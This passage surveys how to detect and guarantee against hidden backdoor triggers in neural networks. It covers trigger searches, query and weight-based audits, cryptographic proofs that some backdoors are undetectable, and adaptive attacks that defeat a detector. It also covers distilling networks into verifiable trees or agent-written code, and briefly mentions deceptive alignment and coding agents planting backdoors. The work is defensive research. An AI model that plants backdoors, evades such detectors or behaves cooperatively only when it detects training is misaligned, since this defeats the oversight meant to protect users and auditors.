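All three methods suit an auditor who has the poisoned training data, or who has noticed strange errors and wants to explain them. When the auditor has no examples of the trigger, the best available evidence comes from methods that search for it.

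### Searching for the trigger directly

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Competing teams received trained networks and had to work out which ones had backdoors. One round used 1,008 networks that recognized traffic signs with more than 99 percent accuracy. Half of them had a planted trigger, and teams could not identify these by their accuracy on ordinary images.

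*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when clean networks are available for comparison, but it is much less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion works backward from the network's behavior to find an input that triggers the hidden behavior. It takes far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew.

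The program also found "natural" triggers, which arise when a network learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. A detector may flag one of these in a network that nobody has tampered with, which would be a false alarm in a search for sabotage but still useful for predicting what the network will do.

Reese and colleagues report that methods built for images often failed on language without a lot of rework. They also say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the network remains an unsolved problem, which is another reason to be cautious about distillation as a cure. They consider the older detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

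*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers in small language models by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of its base model. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token, then checks whether that effect is unusually large compared with a handful of clean models trained from the same base. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two kinds of model with fewer than 500 million parameters.

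Khilar then designed attacks using knowledge of the method, and two of them reduced its success to zero, one without weakening the backdoor. So the method works reliably only against attackers who don't expect it. Cryptographers have also shown that no efficient test can detect some specially constructed backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

Results for methods that run the model vary widely. Khilar cites a method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms. In an earlier competition to recover triggers, the gradient-based methods found only about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly the same as random sentences.

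Extraction has no track record comparable to that of the direct methods for finding triggers without examples. The direct methods also produce suspected triggers, which are easier to check than a fidelity score. An auditor who suspects that "ledger" is part of a trigger can give the model likely phrases containing the word and see whether its behavior changes.

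## What does theory say can be guaranteed?

One can prove in a few lines that an auditor who can only query a network cannot be sure of finding a trigger without trying almost every input.

Let the inputs have n yes/no features, and let f be a network without a trigger. For any input t, let f_t be a network that agrees with f on every input except t, where it gives the opposite answer. Someone picks t at random from the 2^n possible inputs and gives the auditor f_t.

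Imagine running the extraction algorithm on f first. It submits q distinct inputs, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and returns a surrogate g. Now run it on f_t. Until it submits t, it receives the same answers as before, so it submits the same inputs in the same order. If t is not among those q inputs, it returns the same g. The chance that it finds the trigger is therefore

q / 2^n

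An algorithm that makes random choices does no better, because it amounts to picking a fixed algorithm at random. Writing a guessed trigger into g raises the algorithm's chance of a perfect copy to at most (q + 1)/2^n, but makes the surrogate wrong whenever the network is clean.

A million queries find the trigger 95 percent of the time when n = 20, but when n = 200, a billion queries per second for a century would find it with a probability of about 2 × 10^−42. No query-based extractor can be guaranteed to keep such a trigger, whether it builds trees, evolves rules or uses a language model to choose the queries.

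Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the argument to triggers that cover many inputs. If a hidden random rule makes each input a trigger with probability ε, then the probability that m queries include a trigger is at most mε, however the evaluator chooses the queries.

The limit assumes that the trigger could be anywhere, so an auditor who knows something about the network's form can sometimes do better. For example, one algorithm uses queries to learn any decision tree over yes/no features exactly, in time polynomial in the number of features and 2^depth. This is fast for shallow trees, but they can't represent a rare trigger, because a leaf at depth k covers one input in every 2^k. Isolating a single input out of 2^20 takes a leaf at depth 20, which makes 2^depth about a million, the same as the number of possible inputs.

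### Answers that come with explanations

Queries reveal much more if each answer includes a truthful explanation. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider a company that keeps its model secret but explains every decision. If the model is a decision tree and each explanation is the path that the input took, an auditor can explore the whole tree with about as many queries as it has nodes. The network in the 20-feature example can be written as a tree that tests one feature at a time and has at most 24 leaves. The auditor can aim each new query at a branch that no earlier path has followed, so 24 queries are enough to reach every leaf, including the one for the trigger.

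This works only if the company tells the truth. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many decisions outsiders would need to see to check whether it does. In their setting, each explanation gives a region around one person's data and a simple rule that supposedly describes the model throughout it. The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and estimates how often the rules misdescribe the model.

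To test a rule, the auditor needs other people in the same region. If the smallest region holds a share λ of the population, the required sample grows roughly as 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a sample of about this size is enough. They also prove that for any auditor, there is a model and a set of explanations for which a much smaller sample is not enough.

The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. Any linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is less than a billionth when d = 20.

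This auditor has less power than a query-based extraction algorithm, which can create inputs inside a small region instead of waiting for them to turn up. Even a successful check would not rule out a trigger, because it allows a fixed share of errors in each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give the auditor more access to the model.

### A game with a random trigger

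Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a complete description of the network and set an easier task. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, only to recognize it when it arrives. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from some class of functions, such as small decision trees.
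2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to determine which.

A class is *defendable* for a given ε if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

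The random draw in step 2 is essential. If the class consisted of functions that approve exactly one input, and the attacker knew x* before choosing f, the attacker could pick an f that approves only x* and an f* that approves only some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that approves one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether it had received f or f*.

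How well a defender with unlimited computing time can do depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income is above t" have VC dimension 1, because for any single applicant some value of t approves them and another refuses them, but no value approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. The class of all functions of 20 yes/no features has VC dimension 1,048,576.

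For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

unless these fall below one half, which a coin toss achieves. With d = 100 and ε = 0.000001, the defender can win at least 99.85 percent of the time. For the class of all functions of 20 features, with one changed input, the defender can do essentially no better than a coin toss.

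The winning strategy is a form of extraction. The defender uses the function it received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a surrogate from them, and uses the surrogate to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's own answer. Each sample is small enough to have at least an 80 percent chance of containing none of the inputs the attacker changed.

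This defense therefore relies on surrogates losing the trigger, which also makes them unhelpful to someone trying to discover it. The surrogates must also match their networks very closely. A surrogate that matched its network on 95.9 percent of inputs, as the best TREPAN tree did in the 1995 tests, would raise 41 false alarms per thousand inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a related guarantee that holds even when the attacker chooses the trigger. It assumes that the correct answers, apart from some noise, follow a simple function such as a shallow decision tree. Using only queries to the suspect model, the algorithm builds a new model that comes out essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. In the 20-feature example, the new model would be the 2-of-3 rule either way. Like a clean student after distillation, the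 new model protects its users but doesn't show whether the old one had a backdoor.

### Defense without learning, and where it fails

The general voting strategy takes exponential time, but defense can be efficient if the class is *efficiently learnable*. This means that, whatever the input distribution, a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a function that is almost always right.

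The converse is false, because a class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n functions whose answers are random. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker who has chosen one cannot find another that nearly matches it, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. But nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because its answers on some inputs are no guide to its answers on others. The proof uses an idealized source of randomness, and the researchers call the example somewhat contrived.

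For richer classes, efficient defense is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. The theorem covers *Boolean circuits*, which are built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, when their size grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can then change a circuit's answer on one trigger input, and no efficient defender can detect the change, even given the whole circuit and the trigger.

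Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defense works for every network. If an efficient extraction method could turn every network into an exact surrogate that made the network's triggers recognizable, a defender could use it to win the game. Therefore, if the assumptions hold, no efficient extraction method can do this for every network.

### A fast defense for small trees

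Small decision trees are much easier to defend. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender doesn't need any samples. For a tree with at most s leaves and an allowed error rate δ, the procedure is:

1. Follow the suspicious input down the tree to its leaf.
2. Count the different features tested on the way, and call the number k.
3. Raise an alarm if 2^−k is at most δ/s.

False alarms are rare because a leaf reached by testing k features receives 2^−k of all inputs. Each leaf that causes an alarm receives at most δ/s of them, and the tree has at most s leaves, so together these leaves receive at most δ of all inputs.

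To see why the trigger causes an alarm, suppose it passes k tests in the original tree and k* tests in the backdoored one. At least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs satisfy both sets of conditions, and the two trees disagree on every one of them. The attacker may change at most a share ε, so

2^−(k + k*) ≤ ε

The trigger was chosen at random, so it probably reached one of the original tree's larger leaves, where k is small. Then k* has to be large. The guarantee holds whenever ε is below (δ/s)².

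For the 24-leaf tree in the 20-feature example, with δ = 5 percent, the alarm goes off when an input's path tests nine or more features. The trigger's path tests all twenty, so it sets off the alarm. So do 4,095 harmless inputs, about 0.4 percent of all inputs, because they match the trigger on the first eight features tested. Queries are likely to miss the trigger because it is rare, but a small tree has to put such a rare input in an unusually deep leaf.

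An auditor who has the tree can look for the trigger without first seeing an input that contains it. Thirteen of the 24 leaves are at depth nine or more, and only one of those results in approval. The auditor can read the conditions for that leaf off the path leading to it.

The guarantee weakens as the tree grows. Monke and colleagues' RENTT tree for predicting forest types has 7.6 million nodes, about 3.8 million of them leaves. The theorem does not apply to this tree because it tests weighted sums. If a tree of that size instead tested 54 yes/no features one at a time, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that changed about three of the 18 quadrillion possible inputs. The proof also assumes that features vary independently. Many features are correlated in real loan data, so a long path may describe a common type of applicant.

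### Finding the small tree

Rewriting a network exactly as a small decision tree would bring these advantages, but some networks, such as those that compute parity, have no equivalent small tree. Even when one exists, finding it can be very hard.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, study a problem they present as a model of turning a trained network into a decision tree. An algorithm can query a function and draw random examples of it. Some tree with s leaves is guaranteed to compute the function, and the algorithm has to find a tree that closely matches the function on the example distribution. Their earlier paper, *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023), proved that finding a tree with only s leaves is NP-hard, and the 2024 paper extends this to trees with Cs leaves, for any constant C. An efficient algorithm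 that always found a tree with at most 100 times as many leaves as necessary could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof starts from functions that resemble collections of triggers. Each feature stands for a point in a graph, and the function outputs "yes" only if exactly two features are on and a line connects their points, so almost every input gets a "no". The size of the smallest decision tree for such a function depends on the minimum number of points needed to touch every line, and finding that number is NP-hard.

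Shrinking a large exact tree to within a constant factor of the size of the smallest equivalent tree is also NP-hard. Koch and colleagues show that it remains NP-hard if the smaller tree only has to agree with the original on most of a given set of inputs. Any tree can be rewritten as a network of similar size, so having the network's weights does not remove the difficulty.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that always succeeds, but existing software could still quickly find a small tree for a particular lending network.

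### What the weights add

An auditor who has the weights is no longer bound by q/2^n, and a solver can find any trigger given unlimited time. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. If secure digital signatures exist, any model can be given a backdoor that efficient tests can't detect from queries. If particular lattice or statistical problems are hard, certain networks built on random features can be given backdoors that efficient tests can't detect even from the complete weights.

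Even without cryptography, a trigger can be hard to see in a network's parts. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with an example, shown here with four features:

```
clean:      c and d
backdoored: (((a or (b and d)) and b) or (c and d)) and c
```

The two formulas disagree on one input, where a, b and c are on and d is off. Longer versions with n features also disagree on only one input in 2^n. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of input values at least an eighth of the time. An auditor looking for a part that is almost never active, like the trigger unit in the 20-feature example, would find nothing.

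Multiplying out the backdoored formula gives

```
(a and b and c) or (c and d)
```

and the extra rule is now in plain sight. This is a good argument for exact extraction, because rewriting a function can reveal a trigger that inspecting its original parts would miss. The longer versions multiply out just as neatly, though many other formulas would become unmanageably long.

In all these constructions, the attacker either designs the function directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Most backdoors in language-model research come from poisoned training data instead, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits what an attacker can hide. Suppose an attacker labels m examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, and ordinary training on them produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. The training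 process has then learned the rule from m examples, so a defender with m such examples could recover it by running the same process. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn efficiently.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions, both sides' models performed at chance. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

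The theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger, which are the hardest thing for an auditor to get. It doesn't help in the 20-feature example, because the only possible labeled example is the trigger itself.

Kaneko also tried starting without examples. An existing search tool used the backdoored model's weights to suggest likely triggers, and the model's own responses served as the labels. The trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels, and with three to eight, about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So for backdoors planted through labels, the remaining obstacle is finding the trigger.

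Khilar's method for reading trigger words from weights adds some evidence that ordinary training leaves traces. It still worked when the attacker froze the layers it examines, or trained at a quarter or twice the expected learning rate. Khilar defeated it by adding a training penalty that targeted the method's overall score. Even then, the trigger ranked first at some individual places in the weights, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover the trigger.

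Triggers that arise by accident fall outside most of this theory. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when there are none. In that case, no attacker chooses the function and the trigger is not drawn at random, so their guarantees do not carry over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction but could well produce networks that are hard to interpret in a looser sense. Even then, a defender would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.

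## What is gained by deploying the extracted model instead of the network?

In the 20-feature example, the lender may want a guarantee that no applicant with fewer than two of the first three features on gets a loan. A checker can prove this for the 2-of-3 tree almost instantly. The proof protects the lender only if the lender runs the tree, because the network also approves the trigger. The trigger has no effect on the tree, so nobody needs to know about it.

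A surrogate can serve as evidence about a network or replace it. Suppose someone has proved that the surrogate g gives an acceptable output on every input. To apply that result to the network f, an auditor has to establish that f agrees with g on every input where a different output could be unacceptable, and sampling cannot establish this for rare inputs. Someone who deploys g in place of f can rely on the proof even if the two disagree.

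Like a distilled student, an extracted model that loses the trigger is safer to use but misleading as evidence about the original network. However, extraction can also lose rare behavior that people want, such as a controller's response to an emergency.

### How much agreement a proof needs

The drone controllers in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* show how hard it is to carry a proof back to the network. Farooq and Iqbal extracted trees that matched the networks on 97.9 percent of decisions. A model checker then put the chance of a collision during a 200-step flight at 0.3 percent, below their limit of 1 percent. To get a guarantee for the networks, they assumed the worst case, in which any disagreement between tree and network causes a collision:

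risk with network ≤ risk with tree + steps × disagreement rate

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would require a disagreement rate of 0.0035 percent. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would require about 86,000 sampled decisions with no mismatches.

Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated 10,000 flights with the networks in control and found collisions in 0.2 percent of them. The trees probably agreed with the networks where it mattered most, since only 7 percent of the mismatches occurred with another drone within two cells. But the evidence about the networks now comes from the simulation, which would be equally good evidence without the trees and would miss a trigger that never came up in those flights. If the drones ran the trees, the checker's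 result would apply directly to the drones, although that result also relies on an approximate model of how neighboring drones behave.

### Training a tree to take over

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) built decision trees to run in place of a network. Their algorithm, VIPER, starts from a network trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

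A tree that learns only from the network's own games runs into trouble when it plays by itself. One slightly wrong move can lead to a position that the network never reached, and the tree has no examples for it. VIPER uses an existing remedy called DAGGER:

1. Let the network play, and record each position with the network's move.
2. Train a tree on these examples.
3. Let the tree play, and record the move the network would make in each position the tree reaches.
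4. Add these examples to the data, train a new tree and repeat from step 3.

VIPER's own contribution is to weight the examples, because some mistakes lose far more points than others. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. In a version with 19 positions, the network starts in the middle, goes left and turns off just before the end to collect 30 points. A copy that always goes left matches the network on nine of its ten moves, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. A copy that always goes right matches the network on only one of its ten moves, yet it collects 29.5 points at the other end. This second copy could replace the network with little loss of points, even though it describes the network's behavior very poorly.

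VIPER gives each position s the weight

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the next move is a and the network plays on after that. The difference is the most that a single wrong move could cost. In the video game Pong, it is small when the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to reach the paddle. This gives more attention to rare positions where mistakes are expensive, whereas TREPAN puts rare inputs last. But it only applies to positions that occur in play, so VIPER would still lose a trigger that never comes up.

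| Task | Nodes in tree | Reward: tree | Reward: network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. For Atari Pong, a tree trained without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on the standard version of the game and found no advantage from the weights, possibly because their trees used a different kind of split.

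### Three proofs and a fault

The trees were much easier to check than networks. Bastani and colleagues measured robustness in Atari Pong, or how far the input values can change before the controller picks a different move. The calculation took less than 2.9 seconds on the tree for each of five random positions. On a network with the same seven inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree was extracted from a different network, so this is only a general comparison between trees and networks.

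For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at their target position after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They therefore extracted a new three-node tree from a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion. Proving this tree stable near the target, under a close approximation of those equations, took 3.9 seconds. The result is useful to anyone who wants a stable controller, but it isn't evidence about any network.

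In toy Pong, the goal was to prove that the tree never loses. The proof only has to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it bounces back up within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies to the next bounce. The solver Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Testing had not revealed this failure, because the tree had a perfect score over 50 test games.

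Bastani and colleagues note that the tree had this fault but the network did not, and that they cannot know whether the network has other faults. An auditor who took the tree as a description of the network would have reported a fault that the network doesn't have.

The counterexample shows someone deploying the tree what to fix. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, either adding a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer move in that region or making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof depends on exact rules for how the ball moves. The researchers had no such rules for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins.

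### Small enough to read and edit

Proving a property of the tree doesn't require anyone to read it, and few people could follow a tree with 769 nodes. Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted trees are often too large for people to understand reliably, so they study pruning.

Kohler and colleagues kept their trees to about 64 nodes and converted them to Python. Each split can compare two features, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, a comparison that would otherwise take many splits on single features. The programs matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games and matched them on two simulated robots, but could not control two other robots. They also ran about six times as fast as the networks.

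A short program is easy to correct, but the corrections don't change the network, so they help only if the program is deployed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward does not encourage rescuing divers, so neither the network nor the program learned to bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, and the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which almost always matches the height of the ball. Replacing it with the ball's height kept the program working against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball.

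Most of these trees and programs receive the positions of objects, not raw images. A separate system has to find the objects, and in a real robot or car that system would probably be another neural network. If that network has a hidden trigger, such as a white square that makes it miss an obstacle, even a tree that someone has proved correct could output the wrong action.

### Why start from a network at all?

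Copying a network may be the wrong way to get a good small tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) used a solver to find the tree of a given size that collects the most reward. These trees performed significantly better than VIPER's at the same size. A small tree cannot reproduce a complicated strategy, and one trained to copy it uses some of its few splits on situations it will never reach. In the corridor, a tree too small to describe the turn does best by walking right, which it would not learn by copying the network's moves.

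In 8 of 13 test environments, trees with seven splits performed nearly as well as the best possible controller of any size. However, the environments were small, and the solver needed a complete description of each one, which is rarely available for a real task.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for training readable models from the start for decisions that seriously affect people, as in courts and hospitals. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in about one case in ten, and people can't trust it. Exact trees with millions of nodes are an exception, because they match the network perfectly but don't help a reader.

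Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, Rudin finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a three-rule list was about equally accurate:

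```
if aged 18–20 and male, predict arrest
else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offenses, predict arrest
else if more than three prior offenses, predict arrest
else predict no arrest
```

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one error. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably be readable if it weren't a trade secret. So the comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about neural networks.

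The best reply to Rudin is that a network can help train a simpler model even if nobody deploys the network. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5 trees trained directly on the data, and Frosst and Hinton's soft tree also improved when it learned from a network. But part of this advantage may come from weak tree-learning methods. Rudin criticizes C4.5 for adding splits one at a time, which can produce far more conditions than necessary. CORELS, which produced the rule list above, instead finds the best possible list under a penalty for length. As in formula searches, this penalty tends to drop rare triggers, which here gives some protection against a poisoned training set.

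Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. This rule seems sensible for lending or bail, where a good readable model often exists. It would give little guidance for tasks such as recognizing images, where Rudin agrees that readability is much harder even to define.

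### Programs written by coding agents

By 2026, language models could write controllers directly, without copying a network. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs for 57 Atari games, ran each one, studied its failures and revised the code. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), agents wrote controllers for simulated fluids to do tasks such as reducing drag. The table compares these programs with extracted programs from the larger tasks that researchers have tested.

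| Source | Where the program came from | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, half-cheetah | extracted | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Kohler and colleagues, 8 Atari games | extracted | equal or better on 6 | – |
| Farooq and Iqbal, drones reaching all targets | extracted | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Weng, 57 Atari games, median score | written by an agent | 0.83 | 0.80 and 0.98 |
| Garnier and colleagues, 13 fluid tasks | written by an agent | equal or better on 10 | – |

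In Weng's scores, 1 is human level. The two network figures come from two versions of a standard training method. The comparison somewhat favors the programs, because Weng counted the score from the better of two input types for each game. The median also does not show that networks did much better on several games, including *Atlantis* and *Road Runner*. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires long-term planning, the best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 actions.

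These programs cannot inherit a trigger from a network. They still need checking, since a coding agent can make mistakes or add its own backdoor. They can also perform worse if they have to stay short. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four for readability, although deeper ones could perform better. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that a readable program written in a language without loops may fall short of the best strategy.

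### From networks to code with proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose replacing networks with code even in the most powerful AI systems. Networks would be used to discover algorithms, but only conventional code with a proof that it meets a specification would be run. "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," they write. Networks learn well because training can improve their weights in small steps. After training, the network is just one way of computing a function, so they expect code that computes the same function to perform just as well.

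Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. A language model could write out what it has learned, or a second AI could extract the algorithm from the model's weights, as MIPS does for very small networks. They worry that the first approach may work only once AI has reached human-level general intelligence, which could be too late.

In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said people can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code, and conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence. He also reported that AI systems could write code and a proof from a human specification in 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny and 27 percent in Lean. Those rates have probably risen since, but the tasks did not involve extracting anything from a network.

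The proposal is weakest in expecting no loss from extraction, because an exact translation can be as hard to check as the network, and a short program may not do everything the network does. The proposal needs code that is both capable and provable, and nobody has shown that such code exists for large networks. Despite the Atari results, Weng cannot imagine pure Python code solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs.

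Tegmark answers that people don't need to understand the code, because a proof checker as short as 300 lines of Python can confirm a proof that no human could follow. This addresses the worry about readability well, but people still have to understand the specification. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion also titled *Provably Safe AI* points out that a specification for something like "no-one can fly this plane into a building" might be as impenetrable as a network's weights. The Alignment Forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme skepticism that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

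Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as making it impossible to enter a computer system without valid credentials. They also propose a fallback that needs no extraction: an AI system that nobody understands must supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. In the 20-feature example, a gate that blocks every approval outside the 2-of-3 rule would stop the trigger while the network keeps running. It would not stop a different trigger that makes the network refuse a qualified applicant, unless the specification also covered refusals. If the specification determined every approval and refusal, the network would be redundant.
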